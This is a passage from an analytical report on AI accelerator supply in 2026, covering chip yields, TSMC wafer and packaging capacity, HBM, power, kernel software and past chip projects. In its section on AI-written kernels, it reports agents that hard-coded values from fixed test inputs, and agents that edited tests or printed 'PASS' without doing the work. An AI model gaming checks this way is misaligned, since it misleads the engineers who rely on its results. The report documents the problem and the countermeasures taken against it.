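Designers can also make a die that tolerates defects. Memory arrays contain spare rows and columns that replace faulty ones after testing. Accelerators repeat the same compute block many times, so a company can put more blocks on the die than it promises to customers. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 144 blocks, but the main version needs only 132 working ones.

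Suppose repeated blocks cover 70% of the 8 cm² die, and 12 of the 144 blocks are spares. The average die has less than one defect, so the spares are nearly always enough, and only a defect in the other 2.4 cm² ruins the die. At D = 0.1, the yield rises from 49% to 79%. Even with one-twelfth of the blocks reserved as spares, each wafer provides almost 50% more computing.

However, a die with spares gains less from a reduction in defects. Halving the defect density D from 0.1 to 0.05 raises its yield from 79% to 89%, which is 12% more good dies, compared with 40% more for a die without spares. A forecast that applies the simple formula to an accelerator's whole area will therefore understate today's yield and overstate how much it can improve.

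A company can also split the die. Two dies of 4 cm² can do roughly the work of one 8 cm² die, and at D = 0.1 their yield is 69% instead of 49%. This helps only if the company tests the dies before packaging them. If it joined untested dies at random, both would work only 47% of the time. The links between the dies also use some area and power, and joining them takes advanced packaging, which is scarce too.

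A small cut in die area produces a larger percentage increase in good dies per wafer. If designers shrink the 8 cm² die by 5%, about 6% more dies fit on the wafer, partly because smaller dies waste less space at the edge. The yield of a die without spares also rises from 49% to 51%, so the wafer produces about 10% more good dies. OpenAI's models made larger cuts in parts of Jalapeño, so a 5% cut for a whole die seems plausible.

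### The smallest of four supplies

An accelerator needs compute dies, a place on a packaging line, HBM stacks and a powered site in a data center. A company can deploy only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows:

output = min(G/g, S, H/h, P/p)

G is the number of good compute dies per month, and g is the number in each accelerator. S is the number of working packages the packaging lines can produce. H is the supply of HBM stacks, and h is the number per accelerator. P is the data-center power that becomes available each month, and p is the power each accelerator uses.

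A hypothetical company makes an accelerator that, like Blackwell, has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. The company gets a tenth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which the trade press expects to reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Chen reports a packaging yield above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). Each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, based on a 125-kilowatt rack of 72 GPUs plus about 15% for cooling and other overhead. The remaining numbers are invented, except for the 79% die yield calculated above.

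| Supply | Monthly amount | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 8,000 N3 wafers, 64 dies each, 79% yield | 202,000 |
| Packaging | 13,000 CoWoS wafers, 15 packages each, 98% yield | 191,000 |
| HBM | 1.2 million stacks | 150,000 |
| Sites with power | 360 megawatts | 180,000 |

The company can deploy 150,000 accelerators a month, because that is all its memory allows. Several kinds of progress would leave that number unchanged:

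| Change | Accelerators per month |
|---|---|
| None | 150,000 |
| Defect density halves | 150,000 |
| The compute die gets 5% smaller | 150,000 |
| The company adds a second accelerator that also needs eight stacks | 150,000 in total |
| The accelerator needs six HBM stacks instead of eight | 180,000 |
| It needs six stacks and uses 10% less power | 191,000 |

Finishing the next design nine months sooner would not change the number of chips either. Customers would get a better chip earlier, but the company would have no memory for extra chips.

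The number of accelerators deployed can be a misleading measure of computing capacity. If memory speed limits the work, the six-stack accelerator does about 75% as much as one with eight stacks, so the company would deploy 20% more accelerators but get 10% less total computing. The total increases only if each new accelerator keeps more than 83% of the old one's performance.

The model works best over a few months. Over longer periods, companies can draw on inventories, suppliers can expand, and an input that one company can't use may go to another. For instance, if one customer can't get memory for its compute dies, TSMC can use the wafers for another customer's processors.

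### N3 and N2 wafers

TSMC's statements are the best evidence on wafer supply, though it rarely says how many wafers it makes at each node. On November 23, 2026, after bad market news about AI, a TSMC executive met with Taiwan's premier and representatives of finance and industry. The company said that capacity at advanced nodes was still short of demand, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

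TSMC had been even more emphatic on its October earnings call, saying that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Chief executive C.C. Wei was more cautious in the account by 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. He said the gap between supply and demand was still large, but that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their forecasts.

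N3 matters most to AI accelerators for now, since both Rubin and Jalapeño use it. It brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 8% for N2. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for N3, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. It plans to start production in four more N3 fabs:

- **Tainan, Taiwan:** first half of 2027
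- **Arizona:** third quarter of 2027
- **Tainan, a second new fab:** first half of 2028
- **Japan:** 2028

It is also converting N5 production lines to N3. Tom's Hardware reports that this is fairly cheap, because N3 can use 85–90% of the same machines.

TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. TrendForce reports that TSMC has also forecast growth of 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 for N2 and its A16 variant together. The monthly wafer counts are trade-press estimates. Tom's Hardware expected about 90,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, based on earlier reports that N3 had reached 60,000 in its first year and TSMC's statement that N2's first-year capacity would be 45% higher. At 70% annual growth, that would rise to about 260,000 a month by the end of 2028. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives a similar near-term figure.

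These expansions are unusually fast. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, according to 박. But AI demand has grown even faster. TSMC projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers will rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82% a year.

### Packaging and the wait for new machines

Wei said in July on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". TSMC's CoWoS packaging has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce (2026).

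TSMC says its CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, but the absolute numbers come from the trade press. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives estimates of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. TrendForce relays an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026, plus 50,000 to 60,000 wafers of new capacity at other packaging companies. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 for that year. These figures are consistent with one another, but they may all come from the same few suppliers.

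A CoWoS wafer also holds fewer packages as accelerators get bigger. TSMC now produces packages with five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and 张 reports that the company is developing versions with nine and 14 times that area. If CoWoS capacity doubles by 2028 while the average package area grows by half, the number of packages rises by only a third.

Forecasts disagree about when the shortage will end. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, and the severe shortage to begin easing in 2027. Yet in late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible price rise that TSMC had not confirmed. TSMC would be less likely to consider raising prices if it expected plenty of spare capacity within months.

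New machines also take months to arrive. Chen reported in July that makers of packaging equipment needed at least seven to nine months to deliver, and in October Tom's Hardware reported lead times of eight months for chipmaking tools. If TSMC had ordered a machine in early December 2026, it would have arrived around August 2027, and engineers would still have had to install and qualify it. Delivery alone would have taken about as long as Jalapeño took to go from RTL to tapeout.

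In July, TSMC expected no equipment bottlenecks to its expansion because it worked with toolmakers well in advance. By October, it acknowledged that equipment supply was tight, though it said early planning was still helping. It budgeted $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026, with 70–80% for advanced nodes and 10–20% for packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

### HBM output and contracts

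There is less evidence on memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all HBM, and they don't publish how many stacks they produce. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) listed memory as a constraint on AI computing, alongside N3 wafers and data centers. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) noted that concerns about memory supply had intensified in May.

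High margins in the memory business suggest that the shortage is serious. In July, Wei mentioned a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was 67.7%. Margins that high give memory makers a strong reason to expand, but new memory fabs, like new logic fabs, take years to build.

HBM is also hard to make. It takes far more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only 89% of stacks work. At 98% per layer, the figure drops to 78%.

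Long contracts already cover much of the future memory supply. A September headline on AsiaAI.FYI says that Samsung has committed 70% of its memory capacity through 2031 and that NVIDIA still faces shortages. The 70% covers all of Samsung's memory, not just HBM. Even so, a company that uses AI to design an accelerator in a few months could find that established customers reserved the memory years earlier.

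### Sites with power

TSMC has argued all year that chips are scarcer than electricity. In January it said the main bottleneck for AI was its wafers rather than power, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October it had sent teams to check construction and power supply at data centers in the United States. 张 reports that the teams found the large cloud companies well prepared. TSMC also said demand for its chips exceeded supply even after allowing for limits on power and on customers' finances.

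TSMC benefits when investors believe that demand is strong, so its view of the power supply isn't neutral. But it would lose a lot of money if it built fabs for chips that nobody could power, and Wei said that the company checks buildings and racks to make sure its chips don't end up in inventory. Its claim is also only about the total supply, so the large cloud companies may have enough sites while a smaller company has none. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, a 300-megawatt site like the one OpenAI was negotiating for would hold 150,000 accelerators, one month's output in the example above.

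| Supply | What TSMC has said | Trade-press and analyst reports |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | Four more fabs start production in 2027–2028 | Still short in September 2026 |
| N2 wafers | Annual capacity more than doubles in 2027 | About 90,000 a month by the end of 2026 |
| CoWoS | Capacity grows more than 80% a year, 2022–2027 | 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026; 260,000 by 2028 |
| HBM | No figures; TSMC doesn't make it | Samsung has committed 70% of its memory capacity through 2031 |
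| Power | Large U.S. cloud companies are well prepared | Data centers were a bottleneck in March 2026 |

On this evidence, supplies of wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM are all close to limiting production for the industry as a whole, and power is probably less of a limit on average. Which one limits a particular company depends on its contracts.

### How TSMC divides its capacity

TSMC supplies wafers based on its own estimate of what customers need, rather than selling to the highest bidder. Wei said in July that customers could not survive if the company suddenly raised prices four- or fivefold. To make its estimate, TSMC asks chip companies and the cloud companies that buy from them for their plans several years ahead. It has to discount their answers because ambitious customers overstate their needs. Wei said that each customer tells the truth, but that their answers are not accurate when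 combined.

TSMC also works with customers to balance wafers among ordinary processors, GPUs and custom accelerators, which compete for the same nodes. Demand for ordinary processors is growing because AI agents run a lot of conventional software, and this can leave fewer wafers for accelerators.

Large, established customers do best at securing supply. NVIDIA and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced nodes and packaging, according to supply chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TrendForce reported in April that Google was slow to secure critical components and that the resulting shortages held back its products. In October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) described TSMC as increasingly open about its bargaining power.

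Faster design can help a customer secure capacity, though. Chen's September article reports that Amazon's cloud division had expanded its AI chip tapeouts, which gave its chip-design arm, Annapurna, more N3 capacity. A company with no finished design can't use an allotment, so designing quickly helps it claim one.

### Do new designs add computing or only reshuffle it?

Amazon's gain is a reason to doubt that cheaper chip design adds much to the world's computing power. If TSMC can make only a limited number of N3 wafers in a quarter, wafers that go to Amazon aren't available to other customers. AI design tools might then mainly change who gets the chips and who earns the profit.

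Suppose TSMC moves 1,000 wafers a month from an established accelerator to a new one. If both do the same amount of useful work per wafer, total computing capacity doesn't change. If the new chip does 30% more, the gain is equivalent to 300 extra wafers a month of the established chip, and if it does 20% less, the loss is equivalent to 200. A company might choose the worse chip anyway, because designing its own lets it avoid paying NVIDIA's profit margin. So cheap design could reduce total computing capacity while saving money for the companies that use it.

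The skeptics are mostly right about the number of accelerators over the next year or so, when capacity is largely fixed. They are wrong if they conclude that design can't affect total computing, because designers can still get more from each scarce input. What they should aim for depends on which input that is:

- **Wafers.** Designers can cut die area, add spare circuits, or move interfaces and other parts that gain little from N3 onto a separate die at an older node. TSMC says that demand for many older nodes is not that strong.
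- **HBM.** A larger on-chip memory lets the accelerator fetch less data from HBM, though it takes up wafer area. Number formats with half as many bits let the same stack deliver twice as many numbers per second, if the AI model still works well with them.
- **Power.** An accelerator with 25% better performance per watt, the improvement that Shan and colleagues estimated for Jalapeño's revised version, does 25% more computing at the same site.
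- **Packaging.** Designers can choose a smaller package or one that another company can assemble.

AI may be well suited to this work, which involves searching many possible designs for the best use of a limited resource. But saving one input doesn't increase output when another is the constraint. In the earlier example, HBM was the constraint, so an AI system that cut die area by 5% would not have helped until the company found more memory. Designers also have to guess, often two years ahead, which input will be scarce when the chip ships. A shorter design process lets them make that guess closer to the ship date.

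The best chance of adding computing without waiting for TSMC may be to use other companies' spare capacity. Intel offers a packaging technology called EMIB-T, which AsiaAI.FYI reports is aimed particularly at custom AI chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. Packaging companies such as Amkor and SPIL are also taking orders that TSMC can't handle. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, welcomed EMIB-T because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

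Moving an accelerator to another company's package takes a lot of design work, because engineers have to lay out new connections, change the bumps on the die and simulate heat and mechanical stress again. Cheap design labor could let a company prepare versions for two packaging suppliers and use whichever has room. It would still have to qualify both, and the extra packages would add accelerators only if the company could get compute dies and HBM to put in them.

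## Software needed before a new chip can be used

An accelerator with memory, a package and a powered site still needs software before it can run an AI model. Software also determines how much of the chip's rated speed users get.

### The layers between a model and a chip

Researchers usually write a model as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers, using a framework such as PyTorch. Several layers of software then turn those operations into instructions for a particular chip.

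| Layer | What it does | If it is missing or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and runtime | Start work on the chip and manage its memory | Nothing runs |
| Compiler | Translates programs into the chip's instructions | Programs run slowly or not at all |
| Kernels | Do the heavy arithmetic, one operation at a time | Arithmetic units sit idle, waiting for data |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | Models too big for one chip run badly |
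| Framework support | Connects PyTorch's operations to the kernels | Users have to rewrite their models |
| Serving or training system | Schedules users' requests, or divides a training run among many chips | Good kernels don't add up to a fast service |

*HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth et al., 2025), a study of programming AMD's GPUs, describes several levels at which engineers can write kernels. Assembly lets them choose every instruction. C++ leaves some of those choices to a compiler, and Triton, a Python-like language, leaves most of them. Higher-level code takes less work to write but usually runs slower.

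### How a fast chip can run slowly

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. The program that computes it on a chip, called a kernel, multiplies two matrices, takes the exponential of every number in the result, and multiplies by a third matrix. The chip does the multiplications in large matrix units and most of the exponentials in much smaller special units.

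NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, can do 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit matrix operations a second, compared with 1 quadrillion for the older H100. *FlashAttention-4*, which describes an attention kernel for the B200, reports that the number of units that compute exponentials did not change. The exponentials in attention now take about as long as its two matrix multiplications. A simple kernel that never overlapped the exponentials with the multiplications would use the matrix units only about half the time on the B200, compared with about two-thirds of the time on the H100.

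FlashAttention-4 alternates between two blocks of text, so the matrix units can process one block while other units calculate exponentials for the second. It also approximates some exponentials with a polynomial, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. It reaches up to 71% of the chip's rated speed and runs up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. This suggests that the Triton version reaches as little as a quarter of the rated speed.

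Kernels that make full use of a new chip can take years to arrive. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reached up to 72% of the rated speed of the A100, the H100's predecessor. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues report in *FlashAttention-3* (2024) that it reached only 35% on the H100, and that their new version raised this to 75%. According to Hu and colleagues, open-source attention kernels first reached peak performance on the H100 two years after its release. By then, NVIDIA had already announced the H100's successor, Blackwell.

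### Why CUDA is hard to displace

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Programmers have used it for nearly 20 years and have written a huge number of tuned kernels for it, along with tools for finding errors and slow code. Most AI engineers learned on CUDA, and much research code depends on it, so a researcher with a rival chip often has to adapt other people's programs before starting an experiment.

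CUDA kernels translated for another chip aren't necessarily fast. The best NVIDIA kernels have some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate. Hu and colleagues found that this pattern reached only 80% of the best matrix multiplication speed on AMD's MI355X, because on AMD's chips the fetching threads take up storage that the calculating threads need. AMD also hadn't documented the order in which threads access some memory, so the researchers wrote a program to work it out.

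AI models, too, perform best in CUDA, because their training data contains far more of it. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote correct kernels for 92% of tasks in CUDA but 14% in Ascend C, the language for Huawei's accelerators.

CUDA doesn't make every NVIDIA chip fast on every model. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in 2026, it ran poorly on NVIDIA's H100 generation because nobody had written kernels tuned to run it on those chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. NVIDIA's advantage depends on engineers continuing to write tuned kernels.

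### Rated and delivered performance

AMD's MI355X has slightly better specifications than NVIDIA's B200, with a higher rated speed for 16-bit matrix operations (2.5 quadrillion a second), 60% more memory and the same memory bandwidth. In November 2025, Hu and colleagues' best matrix multiplication kernel reached 64% of that rated speed, about as fast as one from NVIDIA's library. But for the backward pass of a common type of attention, a computation needed to train models, AMD's kernel library reached only 30% of the best known speed on the chip, and PyTorch reached 24%.

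AMD's software improved a lot in 2026. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that fixes made one large model respond up to 18 times faster in under 30 days. Such a large gain in so little time also shows how slow the software had been. SemiAnalysis once thought AMD had no chance of catching up in AI accelerators, but by July it thought the chances were good.

In August 2026, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, compared chips on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, which involve long texts and many steps. The MI355X's results varied enormously:

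| Model | AMD's MI355X compared with NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Matched the B200 on performance per dollar with some software until August 21, then fell behind |
| Kimi K3 | Ahead of GB300 racks on performance per dollar over part of the range, using AMD's own serving software |
| GLM 5.3 | Up to 5 times worse on cost with SGLang, a popular open-source serving system; ahead of GB300 racks over part of the range with AMD's software |
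| Qwen3.5 | More than 20 times worse at one response speed, using SGLang |

The largest gaps occur at particular response speeds, so they overstate the typical difference. But the AMD chip was the same in every row, and the swing on GLM 5.3 came from changing the serving software. Quilici and colleagues calculate that, at the worst point for that model, AMD's chips would cost more per unit of output even if AMD gave them away, because the buyer would still pay for power and hosting.

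One missing software function can create a weakness that would not appear on a chip's specification sheet. Until a recent release, AMD's software lacked a function for copying many pieces of data between the GPU and main memory in one batch. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* explains that this made it impractical to keep long conversations in main memory.

Shan and colleagues note in their article on Jalapeño that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can also lose speed, because their very large matrix units are inefficient when a model's dimensions don't divide evenly by the unit's width. If a unit is 256 numbers wide and a matrix is 300 wide, the unit needs two passes and uses an average of only 59% of its width. Better kernels can reduce this loss, but sometimes only a change to the model or the chip removes it.

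A fair measure of a kernel compares it with what the hardware could do. *AccelOpt* (2025), a system that uses AI to tune Trainium kernels, calculates the shortest possible time as

T = max(data to move / memory bandwidth, matrix operations / matrix speed, other operations / speed of the other units)

If the shortest time the hardware allows for a kernel is T and the kernel takes time t, it reaches T/t of the limit. This fraction is more informative than a speedup over existing code, because the existing code may be slow. *KernelShift* (2026) tested AI agents on kernels for an ordinary Arm processor. In two widely used libraries, the human experts' kernels reached only 7–8% of the limit. The best agents' kernels reached two to three times as much, which was still less than a quarter of the limit.

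### How well AI writes kernels

In early 2025, AI models were poor at writing fast kernels. On the 250 PyTorch tasks in *KernelBench* (2025), their kernels beat PyTorch less than 20% of the time on average. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) reports that in tests from May 2026, GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on about half of the tasks but averaged only 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

Under the usual scoring, GPT-5.5's kernels would have averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues changed the scoring by turning on a faster matrix mode in PyTorch, which takes one line of code, and by testing each kernel on extra inputs that the model had not seen. One of GPT-5.5's kernels was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. It passed the standard test because the inputs contained no negative numbers, and it scored a 374-fold speedup.

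Those tests did not let the model run its code and fix it. Agents that can do so perform much better, especially on unfamiliar chips. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 6% of Trainium tasks in one attempt and 77.3% with tools for compiling and testing.

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, tested whether such gains hold in real use. They had five agents rewrite kernels that production systems already use. When the kernels were tested separately, four agents' versions averaged 1.6 to 6.6 times faster than the originals. In complete AI models, the average speedup was at most 1.25 times, and language models stayed within 6% of their old speed. Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. If a kernel takes 10% of the running time and becomes 6.6 times faster, the whole model runs only 1.09 times faster.

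Many of the kernels also failed outside the tests. Only 22 of 110 attempts to install an agent's kernels in a model worked without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on array sizes that the tests had not included. Some kernels passed every individual test but ruined the model's output, including one case in which an image generator produced only texture.

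Chun's experiment in September 2026 used newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the RNGD, a chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI that the models had probably seen little of. Its programming language is new and sparsely documented. Up to 36 agents working at once read the manual, measured the chip and collected 141 rules about what its compiler accepts. After 12 days, they had made three kernels 9.3 times faster on average than the versions the competition's organizers supplied.

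The original kernels ran at about 5% to 22% of the speed at which the chip could load the model's weights, and the final ones ran at 80% to 90%. The entry ranked seventh of 79 teams. The work covered only three kernels from one layer of one model, and Chun tested them on generated inputs rather than the model's real weights.

Chun's agents also proposed shortcuts that relied on the competition's fixed test inputs, such as hard-coding a value that never changed. Chun accepted some of them at first, then banned them as cheating. AMD has had similar trouble with its own kernel-writing agents. According to Shan and colleagues, its engineers added protections against agents that edit the tests or print "PASS" without doing the work. With these protections in place, one rewritten kernel sped up a complete serving workload on the MI355X by about 22%.

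### Jalapeño's software

OpenAI designed Jalapeño so that AI could program it. Each group of cores has its own nearby portion of memory, and a program states explicitly when data moves between cores and when one core waits for another. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI wanted a programming model simple enough for people to understand, with AI searching the many possible ways to place and schedule the work.

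On most accelerators, programmers must move data into fast memory themselves. Jalapeño's cores instead use a cache, which works well only if programs request data early enough. Shan and colleagues consider the cache harder to reason about, and think OpenAI expects its coding agent, Codex, to find good timings by trial and measurement. Jalapeño's kernels resemble assembly code, and some are about 3,000 lines long.

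OpenAI reports that its engineers used Codex to bring three open-weight models that weren't in the original production plan to high performance within two months. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses a type of attention for which OpenAI had no kernel. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote that kernel without help from OpenAI's kernel team. For selected parts of another model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's experts, though OpenAI did not say how close either came to the chip's limit.

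OpenAI reports that its chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt on these models as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The tests also left out the long agent sessions on which AMD's software did worst. Still, three large models reached this level with about three months of access to real chips, which is the strongest evidence that AI can shorten this stage.

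### How far AI removes the software limit

How much software a chip needs depends on who will use it. OpenAI's customers will never program Jalapeño; OpenAI needs it to run its own models. It can check the chip's answers against those from NVIDIA GPUs. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the three open-weight models did about as well on a set of school math problems on Jalapeño as on NVIDIA's chips. A large in-house user therefore doesn't need most of what CUDA offers, but it does need new kernels for each new family of models, as OpenAI acknowledges.

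A big customer can also do this software work for a chip it buys. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. Shan and colleagues don't report how fast the software ran or how much testing followed, but Anthropic plans to deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips.

A company that sells chips to everyone has a harder job, because its customers run thousands of programs it has never seen and have to trust the results. In 2026, one AMD configuration of DeepSeek R1 wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on the same kind of math test, because a kernel used memory without clearing it first. AMD fixed this in June, but in July the score was still about 80% at one level of traffic, compared with 94% at every other level. An engineer who tested each kernel separately, or the whole system at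 a different load, would have missed the fault.

Training requires even more trust because small errors can build up over weeks and researchers keep inventing operations that nobody has written kernels for. Jalapeño will not show whether a new chip can meet these demands, since OpenAI will continue to train on other companies' chips.

Engineers can do some of the work on emulators before the chip arrives. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds on the chip takes only about four milliseconds on an emulator, so they can check that thousands of kernels give correct answers. Predicting the kernels' speed is harder. OpenAI's simulator comes within 5% of the real chip, according to Shan and colleagues. But Chun tested four changes on the RNGD chip that should have saved 7% to 14% according to the compiler's schedule, and they saved at most 2.7%.

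Engineers also need real chips to test many accelerators together under heavy traffic. In August, OpenAI's engineers more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some settings in less than two weeks, and took eight days to go from running a model on eight chips to running a model on 32.

Cheap AI labor makes test hardware scarcer. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers don't have enough GPUs for development, partly because each engineer can now run dozens of agents that all need GPUs to test their code. The shortage is worse for a new chip. A team with 192 samples can run about 27,600 ten-minute tests a day if each test uses one chip, but only 864 if each uses 32.

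Design choices made years earlier affect how much of this work a new chip needs. NVIDIA's Rubin uses almost the same instructions as Blackwell, so many kernels carry over. AMD's MI455X uses completely different instructions from the MI355X. In July 2026, PyTorch had only basic support for the MI455X and no automated tests on it, and AMD had postponed nightly tests of two major serving systems to October. If AI lets companies design new chips more often, keeping the instructions compatible will matter more, because each incompatible change means redoing much of the kernel work.

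In the earlier 36-month example, 22 months of software work lowered the maximum speedup from 2 to about 1.6. If AI halved the software time to 11 months, software would no longer delay the project and the maximum would return to 2, as long as tuning on real chips fitted into bring-up. Jalapeño seems close to the point where software no longer causes the delay. Its software was running large models well in August, while reliability testing was due to continue until January, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the remaining obstacles to be in hardware.

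## Why past AI chip projects were late or canceled

Jalapeño reached tapeout quickly and its first samples worked, but it is only one chip. Companies have started dozens of other accelerators since 2013, and many arrived late or never reached customers. If slow engineering caused most of these problems, cheap design labor should prevent most of them in future. The ten troubled projects below have fairly well-documented plans and outcomes, and two successful programs are included for comparison.

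### Google's first TPU and Amazon's Trainium

Google started its first TPU in 2013, after its engineers calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require doubling its data centers if it kept using ordinary processors. They wrote in a 2017 paper that they designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. Reuters (2023) dates the first deployment to 2015. Norm Jouppi, who led the work, said Google shipped the first silicon without changing a mask, even though it was still hiring the team during the project.

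Even if OpenAI keeps to its schedule, Jalapeño will take ten months longer than the TPU did to go from concept to first deployment, although the TPU's engineers had no AI to help them. But their chip was much easier to design and build. It only ran trained models, using 8-bit integers. It was made on a 28 nm node, where wafers spend about two months less in the fab than at N3, and it used ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, so it needed no advanced packaging. The engineers also put it on a card that fitted into existing servers, partly to avoid delaying deployment. These simpler choices saved time, much of it in the stages after tapeout.

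Amazon's first training chip, Trainium, was about a year late. Amazon had bought the chip company Annapurna Labs in 2015, according to The Next Platform's *Meta Buys Rivos To Accelerate Compute Engine Engineering*. In December 2020 it announced Trainium for the second half of 2021, but the chip didn't become generally available to cloud customers until October 2022. Amazon kept releasing new generations, and by October 2025 it had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic.

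Google and Amazon each needed several years to build a largely self-sufficient chip program, and companies get good at this only after several chips, according to Umesh Padval, a semiconductor investor quoted in The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working*. Even experienced companies still have delays. Chang (2026) reports in *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* that Google's next TPU is late.

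### Chips that GPUs overtook

Meta began designing its own chips in 2020 and planned a large-scale rollout of its first inference chip for 2022. Reuters's sources said that by 2021 Meta's combination of this chip and ordinary processors was slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run more types of model. The chip failed a small-scale deployment, according to Nusca (2025) in *What we know about Meta’s first in-house AI training chip (so far)*. Meta then canceled the rollout and ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs.

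Meta declined to discuss the chip's performance with Reuters but soon published some of the explanation. The Star's *Meta announces AI training and inference chip project* (2023) reports that Meta's first MTIA chip, apparently the same one, struggled with highly complex models. It ran simpler models more efficiently than competing chips and used only 25 watts. The chip worked, but it suited only some of the models Meta wanted to run. A shorter design process would have let the engineers learn more about those models before choosing which ones to design for.

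Meta's next attempt was a chip that could also train models, due around 2025. Meta was testing its first training chip by March 2025, roughly on time. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026), in *MTIA 300*, describe this chip as optimized for models that rank and recommend content. That is a narrower job than training large language models.

Intel's Nervana project was late and then canceled. Intel bought the startup Nervana in 2016, and Intel's chief executive said in October 2017 that the first chip would ship by the end of that year. Only a few partners received it. Intel launched a redesigned training chip in November 2019 and bought a competing startup, Habana Labs, for $2 billion the next month. Early in 2020 it stopped developing the Nervana training chip, saying it had listened to customers and wanted a single product line.

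That explanation is believable, but it leaves out the two years that customers had waited. A chip delivered at the end of 2017 would have competed with NVIDIA's then-new V100, but the one Intel launched in November 2019 would have faced the much faster A100 within six months.

Intel repeated the pattern with Falcon Shores. In February 2022 it announced the chip for 2024, with CPU and GPU cores in one package. A year later it moved the date to 2025 and dropped the CPU cores. In January 2025 it decided to use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip, citing industry feedback, and said it would concentrate on a successor, Jaguar Shores, which it planned to sell as part of a complete rack. By then NVIDIA was already delivering its 72-GPU racks, so the largest customers no longer wanted standalone accelerators.

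### Requirements that kept changing

Microsoft hoped to install its second accelerator, code-named Braga, in its data centers in 2025. In June of that year, Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) relayed that the chip was delayed by at least six months, according to three people involved in the project. They blamed unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover.

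Some of the changes to Microsoft's Braga chip came from OpenAI, a customer that asked for new features late in development, according to TechSpot. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell* reports that managers froze the design despite internal concerns. NVIDIA releases a new generation every year, so a six-month delay sets a competing chip back by half a generation.

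Microsoft recovered fairly well. It began deploying the chip in January 2026 as Maia 200, and nine months later *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) presented the next one. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to roll out Maia 300 at gigawatt scale in 2027. Microsoft has sought TSMC capacity for more than 300,000 chips that year, according to *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026). At its early December rate, NVIDIA ships about that many Rubin GPUs in four months.

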